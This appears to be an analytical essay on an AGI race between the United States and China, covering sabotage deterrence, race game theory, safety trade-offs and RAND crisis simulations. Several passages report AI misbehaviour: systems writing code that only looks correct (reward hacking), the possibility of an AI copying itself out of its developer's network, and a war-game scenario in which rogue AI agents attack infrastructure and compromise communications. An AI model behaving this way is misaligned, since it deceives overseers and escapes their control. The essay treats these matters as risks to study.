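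Without such inspections, a state would have to rely on spies, and mistakes would be common. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and spies correctly identify 90 percent of those but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would report 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones, so only about a third of their alarms would be correct. In the basic case of the model, a one-in-three chance is more than enough to justify covert sabotage but not a missile strike. A rational government would therefore sabotage harmless projects about twice as often as dangerous ones.

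That would weaken the deterrent, because a company that stayed well short of the red line might still have its data centres attacked. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race itself, since states would have the same fears and the same poor information if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also argue that threats would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to secure them. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as trade or unrelated assets, but that would amount to blackmail, which its rival would have good reason to resist.

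### Doing enough damage

Delaney ranks the ways to attack an AI project by severity. The mildest is hacking a training run. More severe options include cutting cables, killing leading researchers and firing conventional missiles. The most severe is exploding nuclear weapons high above a country to burn out its electronics.

Hacking is the cheapest of these, but its effects may not last. Developers watch training runs closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can return to one saved before the damage. Malicious code could also destroy hardware, as Stuxnet did in Iran, but Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it might have reached. AI chips are spread across several companies and many types of machine, and an operator who noticed an attack could switch off the power.

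Bombs would do more lasting damage, but there are many targets. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects require billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that a company cannot easily bury them. An attacker might therefore need to destroy only a few sites to stop the largest training run.

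The company could then move the work to its remaining data centres. A finished model is also much easier to protect than the machines that trained it, because its owner can keep copies on disks in several countries. An attack after training would slow the model's use but not destroy the model.

A state that expected an attack could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. This could reduce the chance of a successful attack to one in ten, as in the table's last column, where even sabotage with little downside for the attacker is worthwhile only if a breakthrough is more likely than not. But such construction takes years and is visible to satellites, and a rival that saw it might conclude that it had to attack before it lost the ability to. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like an escalation.

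A preventive attack can destroy a facility without ending the programme behind it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. A country whose AI data centres were destroyed might likewise build new ones in secret and put the military in charge.

One form of sabotage would require no damage. Delaney points out that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. An American general might then refuse to use the model with any weapon. Making the claim would take almost no resources, but China could not repeat it many times without showing some proof.

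A delay could still be valuable to China. If the United States leads by seven months and sabotage delays it by six, it loses most of its lead. But the benefit disappears if both sides sabotage each other. If sabotage halved the speed of everyone's research, China would need 14 months to cover the distance it could have covered in seven, so the United States would keep its advantage for twice as long.

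### Retaliation and escalation

Under MAD, a state that suffers a nuclear attack knows within minutes that it has been attacked, almost certainly knows who did it, and still has weapons to strike back with. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of these features. No event in an AI project is as unmistakable as a missile launch, and an attack on the project may fail or be impossible to trace.

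Hendrycks and Khoja consider this comparison unfair because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would disrupt a rival's project whenever it felt threatened, and a company that expects sabotage will hesitate whether or not it can identify the saboteur. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, but "preventive attack" is more accurate because the attacker would act months or years before the danger arrived.

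The saboteur still has to fear retaliation. In 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use such threats to argue that a vague red line can deter, while Wildeford and Delaney use them to argue that China would hesitate to sabotage an American data centre. Both can be right, but a deterrent that protects the power grid would presumably protect data centres too, which would weaken MAIM.

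Even a small risk of retaliation changes the calculation. If covert sabotage brings a loss of 0.02 and a one-in-ten chance of a response that adds a loss of 0.5, the expected loss rises to 0.07. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of a breakthrough is above 35 percent. That threshold would be just high enough to prevent the sabotage in the false-alarm example.

Once sabotage began, each side might misjudge how far the other would go. Delaney notes that China has often issued "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might think China was bluffing. Starting with small attacks would show that China was serious and give both sides time to negotiate. But the attacks would also make it harder for an American president to compromise without looking weak, and they would kill people if they went on long enough.

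A country far behind in AI would have less to lose from escalation. China can hope to copy an American breakthrough, but Russia has little chance of doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt the leading projects nor steal their models.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Sabotage can be worthwhile at a much lower success rate than it needs to deter the leader. Suppose the leader holds half of what is at stake and would hold 0.9 after a breakthrough, a gain of 0.4 at its rival's expense. Its project uses up 0.05 and would certainly succeed without interference. If sabotage works half the time, the leader's expected gain is still 0.2, more than the project uses up, so it carries on. It will give up only if sabotage works more than about 88 percent of the time. The rival stands to lose 0.4, so sabotage that takes 0.02 to carry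 out is worthwhile if it works more than 5 percent of the time. At any success rate between 5 and 88 percent, the rival therefore keeps attacking even though this doesn't stop the leader from racing.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe the same problem. A state that stops its AI project because of a threat loses roughly what it would lose if its rival carried out the threat, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first.

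Abecassis distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. A state can try to convince its rival that the project will fail (denial), or that the consequences will be terrible even if it succeeds (punishment). MAIM begins as denial, but if sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to stop its rival will have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A leader that expects sabotage will spend money on protection instead of research, and may choose safer methods if its rival threatens only the riskiest ones, such as intelligence recursion. If the leader ignores every warning, other states will at least learn what kind of rival they face. They also see deterrence as a route to a treaty, because no wary government would agree to pause its AI work unless it could detect and stop cheating.

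In April 2025 Abecassis proposed much earlier red lines, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. Inspectors can count buildings and chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is doing research. But these red lines would also delay the drugs and other benefits that advanced AI might bring, and the United States would have to restrain its own companies years before anyone could prove that they were dangerous.

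Brundage would also allow military threats as a last resort, but only to enforce agreed rules on safety and security. He considers this very different from a pre-emptive strike, because a government would know in advance what would provoke an attack and could avoid doing it. Before using force, the signatories could cut off chip sales, impose tariffs or switch off the offender's chips remotely. Such rules would be hard to agree on, but Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation.

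### Why preventive attacks are rare

Governments have often considered attacking a rival's weapons programme and then decided not to. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked Moscow whether it would help stop China's nuclear programme or accept an American attack on it. The Soviet government showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb the following year. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites, but it never did. The countries whose nuclear programmes have been bombed, Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons.

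Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND applied the research on such decisions to AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider four things:

- how large and sudden a shift in power a state expects
- whether an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
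- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway

The first three correspond roughly to terms in the model. The fourth reduces what a state actually loses by attacking, since a state that expects a war in any case may prefer to fight it early.

An attack on American or Chinese AI would probably be only partly effective, and its target would be a country with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that a state might take that risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, just as the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

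According to Burdette and Demelash, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect the first country to keep its lead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from this in *Import AI 430* (2025) that people who want governments to take powerful AI seriously may be making war more likely. The alternative, keeping leaders ignorant of a technology they will have to deal with, could produce a worse panic later.

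Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. They kept this conclusion in the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The finding reverses the usual account of MAIM, in which China attacks the United States to prevent an American monopoly.

Some possible reasons follow from the model. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and can see what it is worth. It may also use its AGI to plan a cheaper and more reliable attack. Suppose it holds 0.9 of what is at stake and would fall back to 0.5 if its rival caught up, a loss of 0.4, as in the basic case. If its attack works 80 percent of the time and costs 0.1, attacking is worthwhile once the rival has about a 31 percent chance of catching up, compared with 50 percent in the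 basic case. Some Americans made the same argument about the Soviet atomic programme in the 1940s.

Truman's restraint shows that a state can have this motive and not act on it, though his government also lacked the means. A president with AGI might have better means, and only a few months to use them.

### Taiwan

A war over AI might begin over Taiwan, which the Chinese and American governments already expect to fight about. China claims the island as its territory, and the United States might defend it. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

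If China blockaded Taiwan, it could cut off America's supply of new chips without attacking American territory. China would lose some chips too, though American export controls may have reduced that loss by already keeping many of the best ones out. But a blockade would not affect chips already in American data centres. If AI could improve its own software quickly, the United States might achieve the breakthrough with those chips. A blockade would therefore be most useful well before a breakthrough, when China would have the least reason to expect one.

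A war over Taiwan could also make other attacks easier to justify. Delaney thinks China would find it psychologically hard to start bombing or sabotaging data centres in peacetime, but much less so if it were already fighting the United States over Taiwan. The threat of retaliation would deter China less, because the retaliation it feared would already have begun. An American commander might reason the same way about data centres in China.

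This possibility makes the low estimates of the chance of preventive war less reassuring. Either government could add AI to its targets in a war that had started for another reason, and a fear of falling behind might make it less willing to stop fighting.

### Rehearsing an intervention

In August 2026 CNAS advised the American government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. CNAS also recommended preparing to steal or copy the technology in case China developed it first. Most writers on MAIM discuss the reverse case, in which China tries to stop the United States from developing AGI.

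An exercise might show officials that they could not find the right data centres, or that every attack likely to work would also be likely to start a war. It would be better to learn this before a crisis. But if Beijing learned that American officials were practising such an attack, it would have more reason to hide its projects and to prepare attacks of its own. CNAS also wants the two governments to have diplomatic channels for discussing AGI, which might limit the damage.

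### Riding it out

Other analysts would give up on sabotage and try to make it unnecessary. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering whatever weapons a rival builds with AI, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slow it down. They took the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each gained forces that could survive an attack.

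Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would watch Chinese progress closely and avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including dispersed data centres, better protection for power and water systems, and plans for keeping the country running after an attack. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

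In the model, dispersed data centres make an attack less likely to work, and strong defences let a country keep more of what it has if its rival gets AGI first. If a country could expect to keep 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would have much less reason to attack, whatever its rival promised. Building such defences does not require the rival's cooperation, which makes them more attractive than a treaty.

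Supporters of MAIM want data centres to remain vulnerable to attack. Delaney says their position implies that governments should build them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not try to make them secure enough to keep out the most capable foreign spies. Mazarr thinks this gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Weak security would also help thieves other than governments. Brundage thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping the best models away from terrorists and smaller states, and may each be safer if the other's laboratories are secure.

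Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret, heavily protected race would cause panic. This objection applies most strongly to Rideout while the defences are still being built, because a rival that sees a country burying its data centres cannot tell whether that country is preparing to survive a breakthrough or to make one. Rideout also offers less protection against a loss of control, because foreign governments that cannot disrupt a project also cannot stop it if its own operators lose control.

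## Racing at the expense of safety

A country that loses control of its AI also loses the windfall, so every competitor has a reason to be careful. Each may hurry anyway, because a careful country could lose the race to a reckless one and still suffer the disaster if the reckless country loses control of its AI.

### A race in which the least careful can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's s, which is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

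A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable it is, or how capable the others are. They all choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

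s = µ/(en)

If that exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means a team gains as much from abandoning all precautions as from having the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
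|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then take few risks, and having more teams makes a strong winner more likely.

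Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it will probably lose otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A report that a rival is close behind would therefore make the leader less careful.

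People seem to behave in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race, under three levels of risk. Falling behind drove them to choose unsafe development. Players in a game have much less at stake than a government, but a government that is losing a race also has more to fear.

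### When restraint becomes rational

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams have already decided to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries would decide to race. In its model, each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk, and one of them is certain to get AGI.

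The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, each loses c, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where each does better by going slowly as long as the other does too.

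Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2. The table shows what a country can expect when the shared loss is smaller than 2 and when it is larger.

| Country's pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |

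When c is 3, a country that trusts its rival to go slowly will go slowly too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it does better by accelerating as well, since 3 is more than 1. To avoid a race, both countries therefore have to agree on how dangerous it is, not just that it is dangerous. If American officials thought c was 1 and Chinese officials thought it was 3, the Americans would accelerate whatever China did, and the Chinese would have to follow.

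This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country is enough to cause the full loss for both. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful country has some chance of preventing the disaster by winning. If the same were true here and c were greater than 8 (the entire difference between coming first and coming second in this example), going slowly would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

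Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Let C be what a country earns in that round if both are careful, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country must choose one pace and stick to it, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c = 1, the left side is 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in the next round, 1 if the chance is 50 percent, and 9 if it is 90 percent. As AGI gets closer, the benefits of being careful in the meantime have to be much larger. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI still seems distant, but governments also have the least reason to negotiate one then.

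A country could also threaten to race permanently if its rival ever cheated. When AGI is distant, that threat can deter cheating as long as both countries gain more when they are both careful than when they both rush. But a country can punish only the cheating it detects, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

Root is more pessimistic about repetition. In his simplest game, the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. The rivalry gets worse when he adds wonder weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds shared dangers that build up over time. In both studies, restraint becomes rational when the shared danger is large compared with the prize.

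### How haste leads to loss of control

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the speed of AI development affects its danger. In the paper, the race begins with AI that automates the engineering of AI models and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies run one risk for every month they use a dangerous model, and another each time they train a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both risks, and its lessons also apply to later models. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research cuts the later risks by almost two-thirds.

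Slowing down means companies spend longer with each dangerous model, so it is safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time.

Three competing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing power they could spend on making AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If the race continued but every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, the chance would fall only to 54 percent.

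Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, so both figures are assumptions. His comparison of why companies race is more useful. They race partly because each bears only some of the harm it risks, but mostly because each wants to beat the others. If one company slows down on its own, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the danger remains.

Miles Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why companies need the extra time. Developers increasingly train AI by rewarding it for results, and some systems have learned to write code that looks correct to a person but does not solve the problem. Newer systems are better at understanding what people want, but getting them to pursue it is harder. For almost any ambitious goal, a system might be more likely to succeed if it copied itself out of its developer's network to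 somewhere nobody could interfere with it. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to rule this out.

Brundage also offers evidence that competition was already making companies less careful in 2025. Outside testers got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the hurry. But with better testing, companies should also have fixed more problems before release, and OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

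### The case for racing

Before they criticise the view, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
- Other countries are racing already, or will be.

Supporters of racing often argue that it would also help safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of only two months would force it to gamble. Safety researchers may also need advanced AI, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development could slow their research too.

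However, slowing down gives the leading country only as much extra time for safety work as the length of its lead. If the United States is seven months ahead and stops, China catches up in seven months. If it continues at half speed, China catches up in 14 months, during which the United States makes seven months of ordinary progress. Either way, the United States gains seven extra months for safety work, whereas Gan's common rule would add 51. A country could race harder now to build a longer lead, but it would be taking risks today in return for a promise to be careful later, when stopping might be even harder.

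Many Americans also believe that an authoritarian victory would be terrible. Dario Amodei, whose company has done more than most to publicise AI's dangers, writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. How much risk this justifies depends on how bad such a victory would be. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 25 to 50 percent but creates a risk of disaster. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, racing is worthwhile as long as that risk is below 50 percent. The limit falls to 17 percent if the victory would be half as bad as a disaster, and to below 3 percent if it would be a tenth as bad.

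### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a motive to go to war before anyone gets it. It would also be powerful enough to do enormous harm if its owner lost control of it. Even if the owner kept control, a government or company with that much power might no longer have to answer to voters, so a democracy that won the race could stop being democratic.

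Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in the RAND report. A country races only if it does not trust the other to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower dangers. Rapid change could weaken one institution after another until society collapsed, or people could hand over so many decisions to obedient AI systems that they lost control. The catastrophes they list rest on different assumptions, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. If there were five independent dangers, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 23 percent.

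They accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they think the other side isn't certain to, and that what one country does influences the other. In a related argument made with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, they point out that at most one country can win, and that it might not be the United States. They recommend that Washington improve AI safety both on its own and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race.

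The arguments for and against racing both depend on the belief that AGI would bring overwhelming power. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that lost the race, the United States would have much less to gain by rushing, while a badly designed AI could still do great damage.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps disagrees with Brundage, arguing in her chapter that the long, uncertain wait for AGI is the most dangerous time. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, reaching AGI quickly would leave less time for such mistakes.

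She also expects AGI to help governments understand one another. It could simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or how sanctions would affect other countries. Governments and companies could build their own simulators and agree on common ways of testing them. If rivals' forecasts were even roughly similar, each would be less likely to misread the other.

Rivals could follow each other's progress through, for example, published test results or the electricity that data centres use. She admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Armstrong and colleagues' results give her some support. With moderate enmity, two teams are safer if each knows both its own capability and the other's. With complete enmity, knowing the other's capability does not help, and it makes a disaster more likely if capability counts for more than it does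 in the table above.

Brundage's chapter, which appeared alongside hers, gives reasons to doubt that speed would help, though it does not address her argument directly. He fears that automated military systems could react to each other before any commander understands what is happening, causing a "flash war" similar to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare for this. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which left a long dangerous period to shorten, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, hurrying would shorten that period by very little.

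### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI. In August 2025 the government announced an "AI Plus" plan to spread it through industry, science and public services, aiming for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States is more focused on building the best models and China on putting models to use.

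Some Chinese companies have higher ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was working towards superintelligence. But both companies let anyone download many of their models. A government seeking a decisive advantage over the United States would probably not let its leading companies give their models away, although free models help them win customers from American rivals.

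China's shortage of chips makes it hard to tell whether it is choosing not to race. A country that wanted to race but lacked the computing power might act much like one that did not want to, copying foreign models, making them cheaper to run and emphasising practical uses. If Chinese chipmakers caught up and Beijing still did not merge its AI companies or make them keep their best work secret, that would be better evidence of restraint.

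American officials have talked about a race more openly. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. If the Chinese government believes the United States is racing, it has more reason to start racing too.

### Diplomacy and pacing in 2026

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in May 2026, their governments set up a channel for discussing AI. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow created their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so it is encouraging that the AI channel did not need a similar scare. In a crisis, one government might use the channel to explain what its systems were doing. But neither government can rely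 on the channel alone to learn whether the other has secretly accelerated, which both would need to know to keep an agreement.

The argument over speed became public in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes the week that followed. The same month, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

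Trump refused. He sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote. Some commentators agreed, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Garekar thought Congress was too divided to pass significant safety laws before a major accident.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce some risks but not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

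Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI laws and described what the company was already doing. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement that day. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

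Anthropic's training delay probably achieved very little. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, so it can start the delayed run with better methods, and its competitors did not have to wait.

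Lifland welcomed the essay but disagreed with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

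## What officials and experts did in simulated AGI crises

Researchers who model a race mathematically have to assume what each government wants, whereas participants in a tabletop exercise read about an imaginary crisis and decide for themselves what they would do. RAND's history with the method goes back to the 1950s, when its researchers created the first political-military simulation games while its mathematicians and social scientists were arguing about how to study nuclear weapons, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021).

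RAND calls its AGI exercises "Day After" games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Some groups play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players, and they discuss what to recommend. They then get a second briefing on how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so the players' first decision has little effect on what happens next. A notetaker records what they argued about, which tools they wished they had and which plans they thought somebody should already have written.

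Rich Girven, one of the researchers, wrote that by October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That would be 13 or 14 people per session if each lasted two hours. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to a sudden AGI breakthrough is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that its AI has passed what the company considers the performance threshold for AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

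The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. A Chinese plan to build AGI in a year might be unrealistic, and the American company had an obvious interest in exaggerating. The players had no quick way to check such claims and wanted the government to have one.

Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

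Players disagreed most sharply about how valuable it would be to reach AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action and more seriously considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. A player who expected China to catch up within months would have had much less reason to take that risk.

Beliefs about safety divided the players too. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while players more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

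The players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. The government would have to act at once if AGI could improve itself within weeks, but might have years if AGI still had to spread through factories and armies. Players who wanted aggressive action found that it would require "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes".

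Those processes are slow partly because they give people a chance to object. Officials from several departments normally draft and review options before the cabinet sees them, and Congress has to approve new spending. Skipping these steps would save weeks or months, but it would also exclude some of the people most likely to ask whether the company had really built AGI. The players most convinced that AGI would bring a decisive lead therefore favoured a response that would make it harder to catch a mistake about AGI.

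Predd and colleagues based their findings on what people said in discussion, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. An official who already wanted to confront China might have adopted the first-mover argument to justify doing so. RAND could test this by telling some groups that a lead would last three months and others five years.

The scenario also includes intelligence reports that China is racing, which leave players little doubt about it. Officials in 2026 have had much weaker evidence. Nobody plays Beijing, so the sessions show how Americans might respond to a Chinese moonshot but not how China would react to that response.

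### A cyberattack of unknown origin

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. In the four sessions Smith and colleagues describe, held over two months beginning in spring 2025, the players' responses depended heavily on whom they blamed.

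| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI acting on its own | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly ask China for help while preparing to fight it in the Taiwan Strait. If the president wrongly blamed China, he might start a confrontation with the country whose cooperation he most needed. The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications.

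A week later in the story, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their goals are unknown. Every group then said that cooperation with China was vital, and that the two governments should already have set up a private channel for such an emergency. Every group also wanted to counterattack, but did not know what would work. Their options ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise any of this.

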